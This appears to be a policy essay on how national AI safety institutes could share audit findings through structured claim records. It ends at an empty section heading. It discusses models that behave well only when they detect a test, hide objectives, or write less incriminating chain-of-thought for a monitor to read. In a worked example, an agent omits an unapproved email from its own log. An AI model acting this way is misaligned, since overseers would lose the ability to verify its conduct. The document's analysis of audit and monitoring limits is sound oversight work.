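# Coordinating AI safety audits between national AI institutes, and the case for shared claim records

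## The institutes, their network and what they audit

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and sell. Its staff measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network, and how it behaves when a user tries to use it to cause harm. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit that Britain hosted. According to TIME, they were meant to give each government its own technical capacity to assess the newest models. Ten jurisdictions now run or host such a body, and they cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

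The Network is a forum. It does not license models, and it cannot order developers to hand them over or require members to accept each other's findings. The institutes act on a particular model only under their own national law or with the developer's permission.

### The ten members

The members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Not all of the bodies that represent them call themselves institutes, and they sit in different parts of the state. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. Canada's industry department leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which draws on the National Research Council and funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a research charity. Australia's institute is also in an industry department. Japan's institute is in a public agency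 for information technology, South Korea's is in a state-funded electronics laboratory, and Singapore's is in a university research centre. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) links existing state bodies. Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other bodies, also enforces a law on AI models.

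The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses the longer name in its title. The latest change is consistent with a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies have yet to follow the order. Most of the agreements and papers that matter for cooperation use the second name, so US CAISI is still the most convenient label. The "US" is needed because the Canadian institute has the same initials.

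### From the Seoul summit to the first guidance document

The Network's founding text dates from 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the EU met at a second AI summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. It lists steps that the signatories "may" take, such as exchanging information about models, building evaluations together and monitoring incidents, but it is not binding. Germany and Italy signed, but neither became a founding member. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the final place among the founding members.

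The members launched the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they described themselves as technical organisations and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Under testing, they planned to share results from domestic evaluations and to run joint exercises, which several members have since done. All four areas carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For anyone who wants the institutes to keep common records, this qualifier is the most important part of the statement, because it lets each member decide what to show the others.

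In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and gave the Network its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces the UK as Network Coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) emphasizes the removal of "safety". Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name that February, and Washington had dropped the word in June. The effect on auditing is mixed. The Network now puts measurement first, and comparable audits need careful measurement. But agreeing on how to measure models does not commit the Network to judging whether they are safe, and its new name no longer suggests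 that it might.

The first product of the new focus, a list of points members agreed on and questions they left open, came in February 2026. The members do not all want the same things from this work. The UK, as coordinator, writes mostly about trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aim as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

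The members met in Seoul again in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first best practice document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers how to set an evaluation's objective, keep results comparable, log a test run and carry out elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows the ability it is meant to measure. Three members published their own papers at about the same time: Singapore on testing whole AI systems rather than bare models, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to do first when time and money are short. The next round of guidance is to focus particularly on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little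 supervision.

### Evaluation, audit, safety claim and claim record

A safety claim is a statement about a model, system or developer that evidence could support or contradict. Suppose a developer releases a chat model and writes, "With its standard safeguards on, this model does not help people without security training to break into company networks." That is a safety claim. "Our model is safe" is not, because nobody could say which test result would contradict it.

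An institute now writes 300 requests of the kind a beginner might type, sends them to the model and reads the answers. The model refuses or produces something useless in 294 cases and gives real help in six. This is an evaluation, a set of tasks given to a model or system to measure what it can do or how it behaves. The result is a rate of 2%, which alone is not enough to show whether the developer's sentence is true.

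An audit is an outside check of whether the evidence supports a stated claim. The auditor checks whether the tested version was the one on sale, with the same safeguards, whether the requests were all in English, and whether anyone reworded a request after a refusal, as a determined beginner would. The auditor also compares the test with the developer's own records of misuse, and judges whether six failures in 300 are few enough to say the model "does not help". The auditor might find that the claim is too broad as worded, and that the evidence supports a narrower one: in English, the March version rarely gives such help in answer to a single request. The evaluation supplied part of the evidence for this finding, and the rest came from documents, logs and judgement.

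A claim record is a structured entry that records the outcome of an audit. It lists the claim and its conditions (March version, safeguards on, English, single requests), the institute that did the audit, the verdict, the restrictions and the current status. The restrictions here would include the narrower wording, and perhaps a note that the institute is withholding the 300 requests because they could help an attacker. The status would change when the developer updated the model. An official in another country could read the entry in two minutes and learn what the auditor found and what would be unsafe to assume from it. Claim records in this form are a proposal, and no shared registry of them is publicly known.

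*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AI Security Institute's list of February 2026, records members' agreement that evaluators often work "to gather evidence to assess claims about AI capabilities in real-world settings". Members also agreed that evaluators who use results to support claims about real-world effects should explicitly state their reasoning and uncertainty. This is close to the idea of an audit, although the members did not use the word.

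### Who can insist on seeing a model

An institute can't start any of this until it has the model, and the members differ sharply in their access to models. The UK institute has the strongest reputation for testing models before release, but it has no legal power to obtain them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation would change this. Their article is an opinion piece arguing that the institute should depend less on early access, but the events of that autumn support their point.

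In late September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Seventeen days after the first reports, the institute had access again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a wire story that relays the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed its request. A US government request to private companies was enough to shut out the UK institute's testers, and a second US decision let them back in, without any change in British law.

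The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model itself, either when the documents leave compliance in doubt or to investigate an EU-wide risk, and can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's original timetable, such fines became possible in August 2026. Many developers plan to show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so it does not obviously give the Office the early access to unreleased models that the British institute gets by asking.

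US CAISI also works by agreement, though developers have strong reasons to please the government behind it. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. US CAISI has since renegotiated them. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for testing before and after release, in classified settings where necessary, and developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public.

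The wider American regime is harder to describe because the government has kept part of it secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. The framework implementing the order is nominally voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October a federal task force went further on one point, telling developers they must report security incidents.

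The other members look more like research and guidance bodies. The Canadian institute's official description lists research, joint testing with foreign counterparts, and advice to developers, users and the public, but no power to demand a model. Singapore's contribution to the Seoul meeting was a paper on method. Japan's 2025 AI law carries no penalties. Korea has had a broader AI law in force since January 2026, but the science ministry enforces it and the institute supplies expertise.

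### One model, several tests

A developer sells the same model in all ten jurisdictions, while each institute answers to one government. In the invented case, US CAISI might therefore study the chat model for national security risks before release, and the UK institute might, with the developer's consent, test it in the same weeks. After release, the EU AI Office could ask for documents to check compliance with the Act, and Singapore's institute might examine a banking assistant that a local firm had built on the model. The founding texts don't prevent this. Members agreed to cooperate in line with their own mandates and governance frameworks, and none promised to accept another's result.

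Some of the repetition is useful. Members agreed in February 2026 that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so a test in English does not settle whether they work in Nairobi or Tokyo. A second team may also catch the first team's mistakes.

Two institutes' results can seem to conflict when they tested different versions of the same model. If the developer gave US CAISI a version without safeguards, its staff might find that the model explains network intrusion to anyone who asks, while the UK institute, testing the version on sale, might find that it gives real help in 2% of cases. Both findings would be correct, but a minister in a third country who saw only the headlines would conclude that one institute had made a mistake.

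### Why institutes mostly publish evaluations

Most of what institutes publish about particular models is evaluation, meaning tasks, scores and commentary. Full audits of a developer's stated claims are rare. The reasons have to be inferred, but several are easy to see.

An audit first requires access. Voluntary agreements mainly cover access to models, which is enough for an evaluation, but the auditor in the invented case also wanted misuse logs, a record of which version went on sale and somebody at the company to question. Access may be widening, since leading companies have committed to give outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the next problem, which is how to make sure the results are useful.

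Budgets also affect what institutes can audit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts US CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and describes it as having no permanent leader. The French paper for the Seoul meeting offers sensible advice for institutes in that position. It recommends identifying the decision the work will inform, starting with light tests, and going deeper only if those tests show a signal. An institute that follows this advice will produce many quick evaluations and few audits.

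An institute that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has some reason to publish a score and leave readers to compare it with the company's promises. There is no public case of an institute softening a verdict to keep a developer's goodwill, but the incentive exists, and it is weaker for a body that can compel access.

Published work is also a poor guide to what the institutes know. US CAISI stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. NIST is still taking comments, until February 2027, on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a system gives its user. Foreign colleagues can therefore still see CAISI's methods, but not its findings. CAISI's independence is also in question. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes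 a plan for three of its senior officials to report to two White House office-holders. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to industry, while others told the AP that the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Some of the unpublished work may well amount to auditing, even if it isn't called that, but an institute in Ottawa or Seoul cannot build on findings it has not seen.

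## What shared claim records would add, and the case against them

The proposal for a registry of safety claims comes from *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 Oxford paper by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues. The paper is mostly about how models can behave differently when they are recognizably being tested, a gap it calls the evaluation differential. It sets out an audit protocol, TRACE, for narrowing safety claims to account for this gap. The registry appears near the end, in two sentences about system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

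Each claim in a system card would get its own identifier, linked to the property being claimed, the rule for scoring it, the test conditions and everyday conditions that the auditor compared, the kinds of evidence available, and any restriction on the claim. A later audit or a new version of the model could then change the status of one claim without anyone rewriting the whole document. In the invented case of the chat model, the claim about breaking into company networks might be number 17. If an auditor later found that the safeguards failed in Swahili, that entry would change and the developer's other claims would stand.

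Vishwarupe and colleagues give the international version one sentence, in which several institutes jointly maintain a registry of who has audited which claims, and with what restrictions. They do not name a host or a source of money. Nor do they say who may add a record, whether the developer has to agree, how an institute corrects a mistake, or what happens when two institutes reach opposite verdicts. They do ask who should define the "ordinary use" against which an auditor judges a test result, and warn that audits may become theatre if the developer alone decides. They call the shared registry a future step, to follow a first full audit with a developer. Their own three examples rework companies' published reports, so they have no new audit to add to the registry.

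### What the institutes might gain

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that no mechanism can currently confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate, and that outsiders must either trust the companies or piece together unreliable signals. A registry could make each audit useful to people beyond those who commissioned it, but it could not replace audits, because only they can confirm a claim.

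The benefit officials mention most is less duplicated testing. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argued before the Network's first meeting in 2024 that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility with all of them, which would save institutes and developers money. CSIS made a similar case at about the same time. Both arguments were predictions, since there was nothing yet to measure.

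Some evidence has appeared since, but it is mixed and concerns public benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository that held more than 200,000 evaluation results by May 2026. It estimates that re-running them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the most expensive kinds of evaluation, such as tests of agents, so a stored result can be worth a good deal. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. If institutes' work is similar, there is little duplication to remove. Their unpublished work may overlap far more, but nobody outside can tell. The saving is therefore still an inference, and it also depends on the second institute being willing to use the first one's audit.

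There is better evidence that a common record makes disagreement visible. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these gaps will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. The share also falls to about 7% across all pairings with more than one reporter. But some disagreements are large. Evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the same multiple-choice exam because they ran the exam with different software. The repository keeps both scores as valid entries and shows the difference in set-up.

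Batzner and colleagues also re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the scores, answer by answer, with the official records of an evaluation project. On one benchmark, the official records for one family of models contained empty answers, each scored zero, whereas the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs had tested different examples despite following the same recipe. An average score would have hidden both problems. Audit verdicts involve more judgement than benchmark scores, which gives two institutes more ways to differ.

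The advantage of shared claim records over published PDFs is that claims can be updated more easily when the model changes. This looks technically manageable. In the *Every Eval Ever* repository, accepted entries never change, and maintainers handle errors by issuing explicit corrections or retractions. Getting people to keep entries current is harder. Reuel and colleagues' tool has a voluntary field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, but nobody had filled it in for any of 635 benchmarks. This may improve because the tool is new, but a status field probably needs someone assigned to update it.

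The last benefit, less room for a developer to cite only its most favourable audit, is entirely inferred. Suppose three institutes audit claim 17. One supports it as written and the other two narrow it. Today the developer can quote only the supportive audit in its sales material. With a registry, a buyer who looked up the claim's identifier would find all three audits. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the related point that when developers submit only convenient claims for audit, a registry would at least show which claims auditors had examined.

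A determined developer could get around this in several ways. One is to reword a claim until no likely result could overturn it (the paper's term is "restricted-claim shopping"). The suggested remedy is to print the original claim beside the narrowed one, but readers must still notice how much weaker the narrowed claim is. Another is to withdraw access halfway through an audit that is going badly, which leaves no trace if institutes record only finished audits. Opening the record on the day the audit starts would solve this problem, but the proposal does not specify when a record begins.

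### Claims that behavioural tests cannot settle

The most serious objection is that institutes may be unable to verify the claims that governments care about most. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or shows no early signs of escaping human control. Evaluators mostly look for this evidence by observing the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this can't work for a property the model might conceal.

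An auditor cannot use a test record to distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that has a hidden objective but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a possible test. A bigger test doesn't help. If a model fails none of 300 requests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than about 1% of requests of that kind, and with 3,000 requests the figure drops to about 0.1%. But both figures describe the model under test and put no limit on what a model with a hidden objective does once it no longer detects a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, similarly warns that a model capable of both deceiving people and recognising tests could look harmless until its release.

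Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, from the EU's AI Act to voluntary company frameworks, with the access that outside evaluators usually get. For every instrument, that access was insufficient for at least one kind of claim. The count is rough because they checked only four instruments against the primary texts, but the argument about the two models does not depend on it. If they are right, an entry reading "no hidden objectives: supported" would give ten governments an unfounded conclusion at once.

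The best reply comes from the same paper, which limits its thesis by accepting that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or to put bounds on bias and on robustness to specified inputs. It describes Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit, as the strongest existing example because the toolkit mostly keeps to claims of this sort. Behavioural tests would also be enough for the narrowed claim about the chat model, since it describes how one version answers single requests in English. A registry could hold many such claims and mark the rest "undetermined", a category that Vishwarupe and colleagues already provide. Publishing a list of claims that nobody knows how to check might also persuade legislators to stop demanding such claims.

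Evidence from inside the model may eventually shorten that list. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely get the access this requires, and the two researchers say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. The objection does not defeat the case for a registry, but for now the registry would lack some of the entries a minister would most like to see.

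### Weak audits in an official register

A registry puts every audit into the same form, which is convenient but can hide how much the audits differ in depth. An institute that had a model for two days and one that had it for three months, with logs and staff to question, would each produce an entry with a claim, a verdict and a government's name. A busy procurement official may read only the verdict.

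Many of the audits in a shared registry would have been rushed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, counts US CAISI among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Leading companies have since promised outsiders more, but a registry that included older audits would include their weaknesses too. A standard form won't supply missing details either. In the benchmark data that Reuel and colleagues studied, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings that another team would need to repeat the test.

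One answer is for an institute to admit only claims that pass a strict test, such as the one in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim must have a stated policy and scope, a list of the records that would settle it, a named party who writes those records, and a rule for deciding, and the records must be obtainable. For the chat model, the institute would have to write down, before sending the first request, how many failures in 300 would defeat the claim that the model "does not help". If it had chosen three, six failures would defeat the claim, and neither the developer nor the institute could argue afterwards about what "help" had meant. Seth and Sankarapu would add a duty to publish the outcome even when the verifier cannot reproduce the developer's evidence.

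The other answer is to print the weakness next to the verdict. The tool built by Reuel and colleagues does this for benchmarks. Where settings are missing, it shows non-specialist readers a plain-language note that nobody documented how the model was prompted. The policy staff they interviewed wanted clear takeaways of this kind, and several interviewees liked the result. But the team has not yet systematically studied how people use the tool, so it is unclear whether readers act on the warnings. Until somebody does that study, an institute should assume that some readers will skip the caveats, and should keep very thin audits out of the register.

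### Common methods, common blind spots

Comparable records would push institutes towards using the same tests, which would miss the same flaws. Suppose each of two institutes has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it one time in 25. If they run the same test and so make the same mistakes, both overlook it one time in five, and the second audit increases confidence without improving the chance of finding the flaw.

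A common method also gives developers a fixed target. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, so behaviour in tests diverges from behaviour in use. There is no public case of several institutes missing a flaw because they shared a method, so this objection, like some of the benefits, rests on inference. It is still plausible, particularly since the best-known outside evaluators are mostly British and American.

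But institutes can use the same form to record different tests. The *Every Eval Ever* repository takes in results from 31 formats and evaluation tools. A claim registry could likewise list three audits of claim 17 by three methods: scripted requests in English, a week of attempts by human testers, and a review of the developer's misuse logs. It would also show when all three institutes had used the same 300 requests, which outsiders can't easily discover today. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect developers to train their models against any fixed protocol, and they treat the need to keep changing methods as a reason to involve several jurisdictions. However, varied methods make results harder to compare, so institutes would have to decide for each claim whether to repeat an earlier measurement or test the claim in a different way.

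### What the work would cost a small institute

The public evidence on the resources needed is thin and dates from 2024, when CSIS warned that collaboration takes staff time, capacity and possibly money. CSIS put most members' budgets at around $10 million a year, compared with about £50 million for the UK, and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people. In a team of 25, one person working full-time on writing and updating records would be 4% of the workforce.

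However, a small institute would read far more records than it wrote. It benefits if using other institutes' audits saves more work than it puts into writing its own records and contributing to upkeep. Suppose a record takes five working days to prepare and a usable foreign audit saves twenty. An institute that completes three audits a year would spend fifteen days on records, and reusing one foreign audit would save more time than that. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between reading and writing is real, and large institutes may therefore have more reason to complain. The UK institute would write many records that the others depend on, but might find few that saved it any work.

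The sum also holds only if the small institute would otherwise have done the test. A government with no testing staff saves nothing when it reads a British audit. It learns something it could not have found out alone, which may matter more, but a finance ministry will not count that as a saving. An institute that cuts its own testing because it can read other institutes' audits also takes a risk. *Safer together* warned that heavy reliance on partners could be damaging if politics ended the cooperation, and the weeks in autumn 2026 when Washington asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute showed how quickly that can happen.

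Software can do some of the clerical work. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that turn logs from common testing tools, including the UK institute's Inspect, into their shared format. But converters can't produce the scope of a claim or the reasons for restricting it, and those are the parts that take an experienced auditor's time.

### Better reports, or just talking

The easiest way for institutes to get some of these benefits is to publish better reports. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute's paper for the Seoul meeting argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that would help an attacker. If every institute's report stated the claim, the model version, the conditions and the verdict, readers could assemble most of a claim record by hand, without any negotiation between governments.

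However, advice on good reporting has not worked very well so far. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that recommend how to conduct or report evaluations, and measured what evaluators of public benchmarks document. The documentation for the median benchmark included 10.7% of the information on their list. Institutes may do better, because there are few of them and they have just agreed on their own guidance. But even if their reports were excellent, a reader would still have to find all ten institutes' publications, notice that two of them concern the same claim, and check whether the model has changed since.

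Informal exchange is quick, and it suits material too sensitive for a register. At the Seoul meeting, members discussed the difficulties they had met in testing agents, and on a phone call two evaluators can share a tentative doubt that neither institute would publish. But the call helps only the people on it. A journalist, or an official in Nairobi who wasn't on the call, has no record to consult, and what the evaluators knew may leave with them when they change jobs.

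Better audit reports should come before a shared registry, because a claim record can be no better than the report behind it. A registry becomes useful when several institutes have audited the same claim, or when models change faster than reports do. Models already change faster than reports, but institutes publish too few full audits for several to have covered the same claim, and a registry opened now would be nearly empty. Two or three institutes could begin by printing the same short block of details, with an identifier for each claim, at the top of every report. If the blocks proved useful, building an index from them would take little work.

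## Stating a safety claim so that another institute can check it

The block of details at the top of an audit report has to start with the claim, but developers seldom write claims in a form outsiders can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. "Aligned" means roughly that a model does what its developers and users intend and keeps within the limits they set. An evaluator in Tokyo trying to check OpenAI's claim would not know what to count.

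### From an assurance to a specification

The card also contains a result that is much easier to check. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn. Another model, acting as a monitor, rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above and Sol 73 times. If the two models were equally prone to such acts, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a thousand.

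Before a second institute can test this, somebody has to write out exactly what the claim is. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the result a claim specification record. For OpenAI's sentence it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| Property measured | Seriously misaligned acts during coding work |
| Scoring rule | A monitoring model rates the final turn from 0 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counts |
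| Safe direction | Lower |
| Form and threshold | Threshold claim: below Sol's rate on the same tasks (0.135%) |
| Model version | The Astra checkpoint that OpenAI tested, with an identifier |
| Conditions of use | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as its own staff use it |
| Evidence source | OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 past tasks |

OpenAI compared two models, so the threshold here is Sol's rate, but a government might care more about an absolute level, such as one serious act in 1,000 tasks (0.1%). Sol would fail at that threshold, but Astra would pass because its rate was 0.063%, or at most about 0.09% after allowing for chance. Both models would fail at a threshold of 0.05%. An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore produce almost any verdict.

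The scoring rule needs the closest reading because OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the gap between 34 and 73 could therefore come from Astra writing down less rather than behaving better. OpenAI advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when they interpret the results. A second institute could also rescore both sets of transcripts using only the models' actions.

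The conditions of use are also narrower than the original sentence suggests. OpenAI describes the simulation as a signal about risk inside the company, where people use the model differently than outside customers do.

Version and set-up can change a score substantially. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the company's launch post and found that Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card did not give the number of test items. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, the organisation behind the test recorded 63% with its standard harness (the set of tools a model can use) and 99.9% with a more powerful one. Both scores are accurate, but the claim that Astra "solves ARC-AGI-3" is true only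 with the more powerful harness.

The launch post and the system card also give different results for what appears to be the same safety test, which measures how often a model stuck on a hacking exercise attacks systems it has no permission to touch. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 48% for Sol, while the card reports 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Both report 0% for Astra, so the conclusion doesn't change, but an institute trying to reproduce Sol's figure would need to know which setting to use.

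### Existence, bound, prevalence and threshold claims

The "form" field matters because the same test can support one form of claim without settling another. An existence claim states that a model can do something under stated conditions. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. One success would have been enough to support the claim that it can do so. The claim still needs to include the conditions because, according to AISI, its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

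A claim about how often the model succeeds is a prevalence claim, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If an institute wrote "succeeds 30% of the time" in a record, a colleague abroad could run ten attempts, get one success or six, and report a disagreement that is only noise.

A bound claim gives an upper or lower limit. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With its usual instructions, the model produced an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 3.0% of the tasks. One might infer that the rate in ordinary office work is no higher than 3.0%. That inference is reasonable if the test makes misbehaviour more likely than ordinary work does, but it fails if the model behaves better when a task looks like a test.

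A threshold claim compares a rate with a fixed value, as in "fewer than 10% of runs involve deception". Officials who must approve or refuse something will probably want claims of this kind. These claims are also the easiest to get badly wrong, because a modest error in the rate can reverse the conclusion.

Most safety claims assert that something never or rarely happens. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes this as a problem of providing evidence of absence. One successful attack can prove that a failure is possible, but no finite set of tests covers everything that people might type into a general-purpose model. Navaie therefore proposes a code of research practice that aims to make claims open to inspection and challenge, not to certify any system as safe. In his pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central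 claim. The sample is small and he coded the papers alone, but the upper bound of his confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

### Fixing the verdict rule before reading the records

A well-specified claim can still lead to an argument about what the evidence shows. The strict test in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026) prevents this by fixing the policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance. It adapts a practice from financial auditing, where an auditor checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job.

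The paper's example is a firm with an AI agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditor first rewrites this as rule P-7, version 3, which requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a permission, or "grant". A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and include a digital fingerprint of the attachment. The claim covers every such email the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026.

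The auditor asks for three records, each with a different writer. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves. The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- "Contradicted", if the records establish that one email within the scope broke P-7.
- "Supported", if they show that the auditor has seen every email within the scope and that each one complied.
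- "Undecidable" in every other case, with a note of which record is missing.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch in one go.

An auditor who has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step, cannot tell whether the claim is true, because settings do not record any emails. The March logs show that one email, sent on the 4th, complied. The agent's log names a grant, the server shows that a user approved it for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered that attachment four seconds later. This does not prove the claim, which covers all the emails.

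On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address, and the gateway confirms delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation that somebody gave in the chat window, but the server's list of grants, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers the email. This contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have meant to send the email, though, and the verdict does not settle who is legally responsible.

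A third email has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A person may have approved the email, and the proof may have been lost with the log, so the email should be reported as undecidable rather than as a violation. The lost log is a separate finding. In the last situation, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log, which carries valid signatures, lists three. The fourth email is also undecidable, because a staff member might have used the same account.

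An auditor can contradict the claim with one unapproved email and a complete list of grants, but can't support it from records that only the audited party writes. Suppose that in one month the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it sent the same two and a third without approval, which it left out of its log. The log is identical in both months, but the claim is true only of the first. An auditor who has only that log and answers "supported" or "contradicted" will therefore be wrong about one of the months.

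Signing the log doesn't help, because if the agent omits an entry, the signatures on the others stay valid. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

For the invented chat model from earlier, an institute logs the 300 test requests itself, so it knows that the log is complete. A claim about what the model does for paying customers relies on records that the developer writes. An institute would need a second source, perhaps traffic counts from a cloud company that resells the model, before it could call that claim supported.

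The email records were invented for teaching, not produced by running an agent. The paper also does not test whether auditors who follow the method reach better verdicts. Researchers could test this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors give the right answer, which is sometimes "undecidable". The logical points are sound, but the method's practical benefit is a guess until someone runs such a test.

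The paper applies similar discipline to claims that rest on a score. It reports a re-run of a public benchmark for rules that flag AI agents with more access than they need. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, only a little better than the 0.601 for flagging every agent. Its score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources, and on two of them it did slightly worse than flagging every agent. An institute that received only the overall score could not tell which sources the rules work on.

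### The evaluation differential

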